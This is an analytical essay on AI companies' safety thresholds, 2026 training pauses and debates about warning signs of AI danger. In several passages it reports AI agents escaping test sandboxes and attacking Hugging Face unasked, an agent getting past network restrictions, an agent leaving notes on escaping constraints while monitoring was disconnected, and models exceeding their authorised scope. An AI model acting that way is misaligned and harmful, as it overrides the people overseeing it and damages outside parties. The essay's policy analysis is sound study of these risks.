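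Safety frameworks rely on tests to reveal a dangerous ability before it does harm, but in this case the harm happened during the test. To test a model's hacking ability safely, a company needs strong containment before it knows how well the model can hack, and it needs to watch the test closely enough to notice when something goes wrong. Here, the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

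Another problem was that the agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. A capability threshold covers what a model can do, but not what it will do unasked. A company could therefore measure its model's hacking ability accurately, find it below the dangerous level, and still have agents that attack third parties.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays on slowing down, accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He thinks that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a guess about future capabilities, not a finding of the investigation. If he is right, the incident was the kind of warning people hope for, one that comes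 while the damage is still small.

Anthropic had similar but less severe trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic said that one of the models, Mythos 5, had shown "motivated reasoning" by holding to its initial belief that it was in a simulation, according to Fortune (2026). By September the company had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after these disclosures.

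### Astra, from suspicion to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its April 2025 framework defined that level roughly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to Reuters, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls.

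OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts that the company then went further, pausing for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release and keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

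On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the model's full abilities.

OpenAI did better than we would expect from the argument that developers will cross thresholds without noticing. It suspected that Astra was at the threshold 25 days before it was sure, and it acted on the suspicion. But the model already existed by then. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, and the company evidently had to pause some work because it had been going on under weaker safeguards. A developer that discovers such an ability only by testing a trained model is too late to protect the earlier stages of its development.

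The case also shows that the time between levels can be short. OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity as a precaution, and its first Critical rating about seven months later.

### Past one weapons threshold and short of the next

Anthropic now has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be past CB-1 but short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It offered that model only to approved users and released Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, to everyone else.

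In November Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 as well. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports on an exercise in which participants worked with the model for up to 16 hours. Of the 16 people given a task about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they couldn't have completed it in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days. The estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, was 8.4 days.

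Anthropic had good reasons not to raise the rating. No submission had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its minor variations on existing work were. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that the company doesn't say what result would have changed its mind. Its estimate of the time saved nearly doubled in less than two months without changing the rating, and outsiders can't tell whether another doubling would change it. He also doubts that this method would detect a sudden improvement in advance.

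### When AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic has another threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, which would leave people less time to check each model before the next one arrives. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can meet this threshold in either of two ways. It can have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" two years' worth of ordinary progress in a single year. The second way also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that even greater acceleration seem likely to follow.

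Progress here means improvement in the models, not the productivity of the people who build them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's figures for both. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Scores on the company's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The productivity figure is much weaker evidence because it comes from informal polls and interviews.

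In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in that version. The central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

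METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied progress 1.97 times as fast as usual, or nearly two ordinary years' progress in one year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

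METR also spent 11 weeks examining data inside Anthropic. It concluded that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Extra computing power didn't explain the change. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.)

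On 9 November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and said that the model didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. It estimated the acceleration at a factor of 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of its 100 fits to the data gave a factor of 2 or more. Mowshowitz objects that these figures don't rule out a doubling. His objection is fair as a matter of consistency, because in 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 when it couldn't rule a threshold out. By that standard, a roughly one-in-three chance of a doubling would have been enough for stricter safeguards.

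The next day Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, in an amendment to its prospectus (the legal document a company files before selling shares to the public). The two statements are compatible because the first concerns one model, while the second relies on what Anthropic expects from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Of the six cases, this comes closest to a developer identifying a threshold in advance. Anthropic didn't wait for a clear measurement, which might have come too late. Benchmark scores measure finished models, so they show faster progress only after the research that produced it is over. Zinner found that Anthropic had learned this from experience. In its first prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

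Outsiders can't tell how good the forecast was. The filing doesn't identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster.

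It is also unclear what followed the declaration. Anthropic told investors it was "evaluating the implications". Its policy for this stage includes recording all critical development work and using AI to search the records for threats from staff or AI systems. Anthropic also plans more research on security and systematic checks of whether its models are aligned. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company had already completed one item, an automated system for finding ways round its weapons filters, by 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule.

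The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic's plans for this threshold don't include an automatic halt.

### Moving the line or changing the response

A company under pressure from rivals can raise a threshold, so that a model needs more dangerous abilities before the company acts, or it can keep the threshold and do less when a model reaches it. Raising the threshold is worse for outsiders, because they may never hear that a model reached the old level. If only the response changes, they still learn that a model reached the threshold and can ask why the company did so little.

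In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly disclose the adjustment, and check that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer. The same revision removed the threshold for persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking as a separate category of danger.

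The clause makes some sense for misuse, where a second model with the same ability adds less danger than the first, but much less sense for loss of control, where each developer's model adds its own danger. If every company adopted such a clause, each could lower its standards almost to those of the least careful one.

Anthropic made a larger change to its response in February 2026. Its earlier policy was to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic had replaced this rule with more flexible responses. One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company thus gave competition as a reason for weakening the rule, which is direct evidence of a race to the bottom.

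There is a case for the change, because a promise that a company would break under pressure falsely reassures the public, and certainty about safety may be impossible. But a strict promise is useful even before it is tested, because staff, investors and regulators can hold the company to it. When Anthropic declared its research threshold met nine months later, it had more freedom to decide what to do than a binary rule would have allowed.

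Thresholds can also shift without anyone rewriting them. Anthropic hasn't stated what test result would put a model at CB-2, so it could apply the threshold more leniently from one model to the next without changing its policy. There is no evidence that it has done so, but outsiders have no stated cutoff to check its decisions against.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies nevertheless slowed down several times in 2026, sometimes at considerable cost. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic said on 14 August that it wouldn't have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report. By the end of the month, it had disclosed that it had slowed some work too.

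According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems where its models work. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning.

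Roon, a popular AI commentator, asked on X whether the two companies' pauses were a success for the idea of pacing. Fortune reports that he added that next time the companies should act "proactively", before any loss of control.

The next pause was reactive. In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI later said it had acted "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

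It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is one of the clearest cases of a company withholding a product for safety reasons, and the reason was the model's behaviour rather than a new level of capability.

Anthropic says its largest delay was proactive. It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the company would wait longer if necessary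 and will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These efforts are substantial, but they also suggest that much work remained when the company declared that it had met its research threshold. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic had planned to make its AI harder to steal by the time it reached that threshold. The standard it now wants for its next model may be stricter than that plan required, so the model's delay doesn't prove that Anthropic was late in carrying out the plan.

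The declaration did not cause the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus of 26 October. That was 15 days before the company told investors it had met the threshold.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has recently doubled every 89 days. At that pace, it grows by about 40% in six weeks. A delay of that length might be enough to lose a lead, but it is short compared with the years that alignment research could take.

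It may also have set Anthropic back less than it seems. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, observes that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about as much during the autumn, in which case Anthropic lost little time relative to its closest rival. Dearnaley doesn't consider this cynical. He argues that a company shouldn't go slower than everyone else if it thinks it would handle powerful AI more safely than they would.

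The first version of Mythos may be a better example of a sacrifice. Anthropic held it back from February to June 2026, and according to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead as a result.

### Whether outsiders can check a pause

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and outsiders may not learn when pretraining starts. Tech Trenches objects that the company also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to resume. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether the pause was part of a normal cycle, in which Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

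Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay entirely. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did move something. Another reader argues that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. These arguments support the claim that a delay happened, but they don't show how long it would have been without the safety work or how much capability research continued in the meantime.

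Anthropic still released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Mythos 5.2 in November. But *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures can keep up. Outsiders can check this pause more easily than a training date, because they would notice a release.

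Amodei proposes checking what happens inside companies by embedding independent evaluators who have the same access as employees. He calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. In September, Anthropic promised to do this, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises both commitments but thinks neither company has fully kept its promise, partly because each has intellectual property to protect.

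Under the terms of reviews so far, evaluators have been able to see a great deal or publish nearly everything they saw, but not both. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither. The larger METR investigation had far better access, but redactions removed most of its best evidence.

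### Race to the top and race to the bottom

Amodei believes that a careful company can improve its rivals' behavior by showing that responsible practices are possible and then relying on "market-like forces" to spread them. He calls this a "race to the top", and he doesn't use the phrase to mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

The embedded evaluators are his best evidence from 2026. Anthropic committed to them without waiting for anyone, OpenAI matched the commitment, and the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September, recommended similar steps. The precautionary ratings of 2025 fit the same pattern, since OpenAI treated a model as High without proof two months after Anthropic did something similar. But OpenAI may have decided this independently, because both companies were having the same difficulty ruling out capabilities.

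Anthropic and the other developers influenced each other. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training while Anthropic was still saying that it didn't need to pause. Both companies' agents had just broken into other organisations, so fear of another incident explains their caution at least as well as competition over safety does.

Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that the industry's best practices are still badly inadequate, so rivals could copy every one of them and remain in danger. Amodei admits that Anthropic's lead also speeds up the field. Spreading the best practices might justify that if they were good enough.

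OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened their written rules. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements in response to a careless rival, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because of competitors. In June, Anthropic said it would support a pause only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026).

Yet the companies then did more than those rules required. In February the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Between August and November, Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down anyway, for weeks at a time. Companies can evidently show some restraint despite competition, though neither of these two has tested how much.

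Investors may also tolerate some caution. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% the day the six-week delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay, but they clearly didn't panic. If a delay of this length doesn't lower a company's share price, more companies can afford one.

Rivals have copied practices that are easy to see and fairly easy to adopt, such as precautionary ratings and outside evaluators. More burdensome measures, such as pauses, mostly followed incidents or bad behaviour in tests, and each company decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. Under that uncertainty, a company can justify a pause of several weeks more easily than one of several years, but it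 can't tell in advance which its next threshold will require.

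## The reply that the danger is not yet evident

Many people who oppose slowing AI down have no quarrel with the logic of the argument for it. They say that nobody has shown a danger large enough to justify the cost. This reply bundles together four claims, and a person can believe any one of them without the others:

- Present AI systems aren't dangerous.
- The systems that people fear are too far off to plan for.
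- A serious danger would show itself in smaller harms first.
- Governments need evidence before they make costly rules.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has defended most of them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that AI poses risks but want a strong justification before governments restrict it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long doubted that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, yet he signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause.

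### Whether present systems are dangerous

In an interview with Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), LeCun said he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and isn't troubled by the incidents of 2026. He blames the Hugging Face attack on the sandboxes (isolated test environments), which he called "leaky and horribly designed", and says many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity. He thinks the agents did exactly what people had asked, and that better design and oversight would have prevented the attack. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, also holds OpenAI's management responsible.

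Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney give a fuller version of this reply in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). They argue that a language model's internal numbers don't change while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the attack, and that its only goals come from people and the surrounding software. They conclude that the attack exposed a gross security failure at OpenAI. They dislike talk of agents "going rogue" because it shifts blame from the company to the technology.

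They are right about who was responsible. But a preventable accident can still be deadly, and by their explanation people are safe from these models only while the models' containment has no gaps. OpenAI had two months to fix its containment, and in September another agent still got past its network restrictions. LeCun could answer that better engineers would have fixed it, but the companies whose engineering he criticises are the ones training the most capable models, so their mistakes are part of the danger.

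Kapoor and Narayanan don't make this claim. They wrote in May 2026, before the attack, that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. The claim is much stronger if it concerns only extinction, since nobody died in the 2026 incidents.

### Whether the feared systems are too far away

In 2024 LeCun mocked a call to work out urgently how to control AI much smarter than people. He wanted to see the first hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat, according to *Un pionier al Inteligenței Artificiale spune că AI rivalizează cu animalele*, a Romanian report of his *Wall Street Journal* interview. He still sees a "huge gap". In October 2026 he said that no robot can do what an untrained ten-year-old can, and that no car fully drives itself, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours (The Korea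 Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). He thinks language models will never reach humanlike intelligence, and his own company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose company sells language models, said in January 2026 that present systems were "nowhere near" human-level AI (Fortune, 2026).

If a catastrophe requires skill in the physical world, this gap is reassuring. So is the trial in which novices with AI models did no better at core laboratory tasks than novices without them, at least for mid-2025 models.

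But LeCun also says that language models excel where sequences are predictable, as in coding and mathematics. Those are the skills a model needs to attack computer networks or speed up AI research, so either danger could arise before a robot can load a dishwasher. Riemer and Peter's own reasoning also weakens the comparison with a cat. They deny that human and machine intelligence lie on a single scale, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they are right, a system could be worse than a cat at most things and still be dangerous because of one thing it does well.

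Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slow for a different reason. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, they divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation (turning the invention into a useful tool) and diffusion (getting people to adopt it), and place most generative AI at the invention stage. This is a good reason to expect AI to affect jobs slowly. They don't apply the same reasoning to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work.

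Whether a danger is too distant to plan for also depends on how long the plan takes. Congress can take several years to act, as Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). If a law takes three years to pass and two more to enforce, lawmakers have to start now on a danger five years away. Hassabis apparently thinks a danger can be distant and still call for caution. According to Oh in *Can the world really control AI before it's too late?*, he backed Amodei's call for slower progress eight months after his "nowhere near" remark.

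### Whether there would be an alarm

In 2023 LeCun told the Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo that aircraft became reliable through decades of trial and correction, and that AI needs the same process (*AI에 인류멸종? 1초도 믿은 적 없다*). That process works only if the early failures are small enough to survive. LeCun thinks they will be, because he rejects the idea of a "hard take-off", in which a superintelligent system improves itself beyond human control as soon as someone turns it on. In an interview reported in Business Today's *Completely ridiculous*, he said that no real process stays exponential for very long.

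Kapoor and Narayanan cite the history of the internet. Self-copying programs called worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds brought down leading websites. Companies then paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and patched it faster. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that government action might have reduced the harm.

These precedents are weaker evidence about a loss of control, where the first large failure might be irreversible even without a hard take-off.

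Yudkowsky raised a further difficulty in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He cited an experiment by Latané and Darley in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. The smoke was reported by 75% of those who sat alone, but by only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no such signal for AI. People would disagree about whether each advance was important, and experts would go on disagreeing until very late. Even people close to a breakthrough can misjudge how far away it is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years off, two years before he flew.

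Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that she doubted fear of embarrassment explains as much as Yudkowsky thought. People also respond to many dangers that have no alarm, including climate change, as evidence builds up and they argue about it. Genetic engineering is another example. In the 1970s, as Oh recounts, scientists who feared they might create dangerous organisms voluntarily halted their experiments before anyone had been harmed, and met at Asilomar in California to discuss rules.

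The events of 2026 partly support each of them. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed slower development, and two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in response to runaway models, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2*. They did this without a universally accepted signal. But Donald Trump attributed the warnings to "very negative forces", and others suspected that companies wanted a slowdown to gain time to raise money, according to the Korea Times editorial *Seoul must weigh in on AI risks* (2026). An alarm of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind would have made it embarrassing to carry on as before, and the attack didn't do that.

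People also reacted more to the report on the attack than to the attack itself. OpenAI gave two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, access to its information for six days. Their 91-page report came out about six weeks after the attack became public, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, describes astonished messages spreading within hours.

### What the absence of warnings proves

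Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the threshold is near, meaning that the next generation of models will cross it. If it isn't near, he expects a 10% chance of seeing a serious warning anyway. How much a quiet year should reassure him depends on how likely a warning would be if the threshold were near. If that figure is 90%, the chance that it is near after a year without warnings is

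(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 4.5%

The numerator is the chance that the threshold is near and gives no warning. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the threshold is far and gives no warning. The table compares three beliefs.

| Belief | Chance of a warning if near | Chance of a warning if far | Chance that it is near, no warning seen | Chance that it is near, warning seen |
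|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger usually gives notice | 90% | 10% | 5% | 79% |
| Danger rarely gives notice | 20% | 10% | 28% | 46% |
| Incidents happen either way | 90% | 80% | 18% | 33% |

LeCun's comparison with aircraft fits the first row, where a year without incident should greatly reduce concern. Yudkowsky's view is closer to the second row, where such a year should change almost nothing. They could agree on every fact about present models and still disagree widely about the risk, because they disagree about whether warning signs would appear before serious danger.

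Anyone who takes quiet years as strong reassurance has to take an incident as a strong warning. A sceptic can't use the first row until an attack happens and then switch to the third, saying badly run companies were always going to have accidents. If he believed that all along, the earlier quiet should have reassured him much less. Likewise, someone who thinks danger rarely gives notice shouldn't treat one incident as proof, since on his own figures it only brings the chance to 46%.

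Even a 5% risk is too high for some people. The climber who valued his life at 100 times the gain from a rung refused any step with a risk above about 1%. A year without visible harm is also less reassuring if harm can appear long after someone triggers it.

### Rival readings of the Hugging Face attack

How much the attack should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it would have been if the threshold were still far away. LeCun thinks it would have been quite likely, given the leaky sandboxes. The target also made the attack easier. The programmer Martin Alderson, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that Hugging Face has to run untrusted models and code as part of its business, which gives attackers many more ways in than they have at most companies. The break-in is therefore weak evidence about what the agents could do to a well-defended system.

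Some people went further and called it a publicity stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that this is ridiculous because OpenAI took days to notice that its models had attacked a partner, and the police became involved. A company might profit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but it would probably lose more from customers learning that it can't control those models.

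Another group of readers objected that software has no intentions, so there was no rebellion to fear. Platformer replies that a company whose servers are under attack won't care whether the attacker is sentient. This seems right, and the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. LeCun, Riemer and Peter think the agents were pursuing the task they had been given, and people who worry about alignment fear that a system will pursue its task by means nobody wanted.

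The newsletter Against Moloch, in *AI Radar #35*, called the attack the first warning shot and the first clear demonstration of what happens when alignment falls behind capability. Others drew narrower lessons about containment. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, compared the attack to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI judged the model's intent only once, at the start of the test, and should have reassessed the model as the test went on (Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*). The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for failures that are bound to happen in complex, tightly connected systems. If the term fits, LeCun is too optimistic in calling such incidents totally preventable.

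Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them cooperated in attacking a company that nobody had asked them to attack. Platformer also cites a Reuters report that an agent at OpenAI had left notes explaining how later agents could escape the company's constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters couldn't establish whether these events were connected with the attack. If the report is accurate, OpenAI had warnings before July that outsiders didn't have.

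The agents' behaviour is therefore better evidence of danger than the break-in. Careless companies would have produced leaks in any year, but agents that organise themselves to exploit a leak are newer. The 80% in the table's last row looks too high for them, though nobody has a record of comparable cases from which to estimate the right figure.

### Safeguards that hide the warnings

If small failures are useful warnings, preventing them has a downside. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne use this idea to argue against AI safety work. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher before she falls. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a fall from her current height would break a few bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her.

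Their argument about AI has the same form. A safety failure will happen at some point. The more powerful the AI is when it first fails, the worse the result. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, so they shouldn't take the safety measures. (Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they say other definitions would work. No AI system has yet failed by that standard.)

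An obvious reply is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. The paper gives three reasons to doubt this. Every safeguard depends at some point on people or equipment that can fail. Each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, while causing damage doesn't require near-perfection. And if AI systems help with both attack and defence, even a brief lag in defence could let an attack succeed.

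The argument doesn't require the late failure to be certain. Suppose an early failure does 1 unit of harm and a late one does 100. If safety measures replace an early failure that was certain to happen with a probability q of a late one, they increase expected harm whenever q is above 1%.

That calculation counts only the first failure, but a climber who falls from four feet can get up and start again. Suppose an early AI failure has a 50% chance of leading people to fix the problem, and otherwise they carry on until the late failure. The expected harm without safety measures is 1 + 50 = 51, so the measures are worthwhile as long as q is below 51%. The argument succeeds only if people reliably learn from early failures, and the mixed reaction to the July attack gives little reason to expect that they will. Cappelen and colleagues themselves consider the reply that a more serious first failure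 might teach people more.

Their argument is more convincing as a warning about evidence. If a developer quietly corrects every small fault, warnings become less likely even when the threshold is near, which moves everyone from the table's first row towards its second. The remedy is for developers to publish the faults as well as correct them. Reporting every near miss preserves most of the information without the harm.

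### Whether costly rules should wait for evidence

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden advance could leave society unprepared and possibly unable to respond in time.

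Kapoor and Narayanan's essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) makes the best case for waiting. It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson thinks that dangers unknown even to developers justify measures such as banning the sale of a model. They reply that a measure needs stronger justification the more it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses the ordinary democratic process.

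They also doubt that such restrictions would work. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent. They estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, governments would need to license models, then restrict open ones, and perhaps control research. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. It later gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

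Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into resilience instead, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA or helping hospitals find flaws in their software. The July attack is some evidence for their view. Platformer reports that Hugging Face couldn't use American frontier models to defend itself because the US government had made the companies limit those models' hacking abilities, so Hugging Face used Chinese models.

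A rule is worth its cost when

p × e × L > c

where p is the probability of a catastrophe without the rule, e the share of that risk the rule would remove, L the loss, and c the cost of the rule. With the cost set at 1, invented figures give:

| Loss from a catastrophe | Share of the risk the rule removes | Probability at which the rule is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | above 2% |
| 100 | 2% | above 50% |
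| 5 | 50% | above 40% |

A government that believes a catastrophe is 28% likely should adopt the rule in the top row and reject the other two. The demand for evidence is therefore too simple if it concerns only how likely the danger is. Kapoor and Narayanan's more important claim is that e is small. They are right if a restriction delays attackers by a few months and nobody uses that time, but e is larger if defenders use it to repair software. They acknowledge that testing models before release could give defenders time.

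Their argument also covers misuse, and resilience is a less complete answer to loss of control. Better-defended networks would make it harder for runaway agents to spread, but they wouldn't stop a developer from training a system it can't control.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell object to the demand for evidence itself in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Tobacco companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades. AI companies hold most of the information about their own models, so a government that waits for proof is relying on evidence that the regulated industry controls. Casper and his colleagues propose rules designed to produce evidence, such as requirements to register models and report incidents. Bommasani and colleagues, who defend evidence-based policy in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), also want governments to encourage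 testing before release and to protect outside researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan agree about transparency and audits. The two camps disagree mainly about restrictions, and in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were still waiting for concrete federal action even on the measures both camps support.

Some writers want governments to prepare restrictions without yet imposing them. *Radical Optionality* recommends building the institutions now, on the grounds that nobody knows what abilities advanced AI will have but some government oversight is inevitable. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* presents proposals from people who aren't sure that slowing down is worthwhile. They would target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and they warn that their preferred way of slowing down will be impossible without preparation. This preparation lowers c, so it needs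 less evidence, but it protects nobody until a government uses it, and someone still has to decide how much evidence would justify doing so.

### A change of mind

Amodei waited for evidence and then changed his position. In his June 2026 essay, he says that in 2023 and 2024 he thought AI might one day help make biological weapons or even threaten humanity, but couldn't tell what form the risks would take. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Laws written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. By June 2026 he considered the risks "clearly here" and asked for a regime like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse a model's release.

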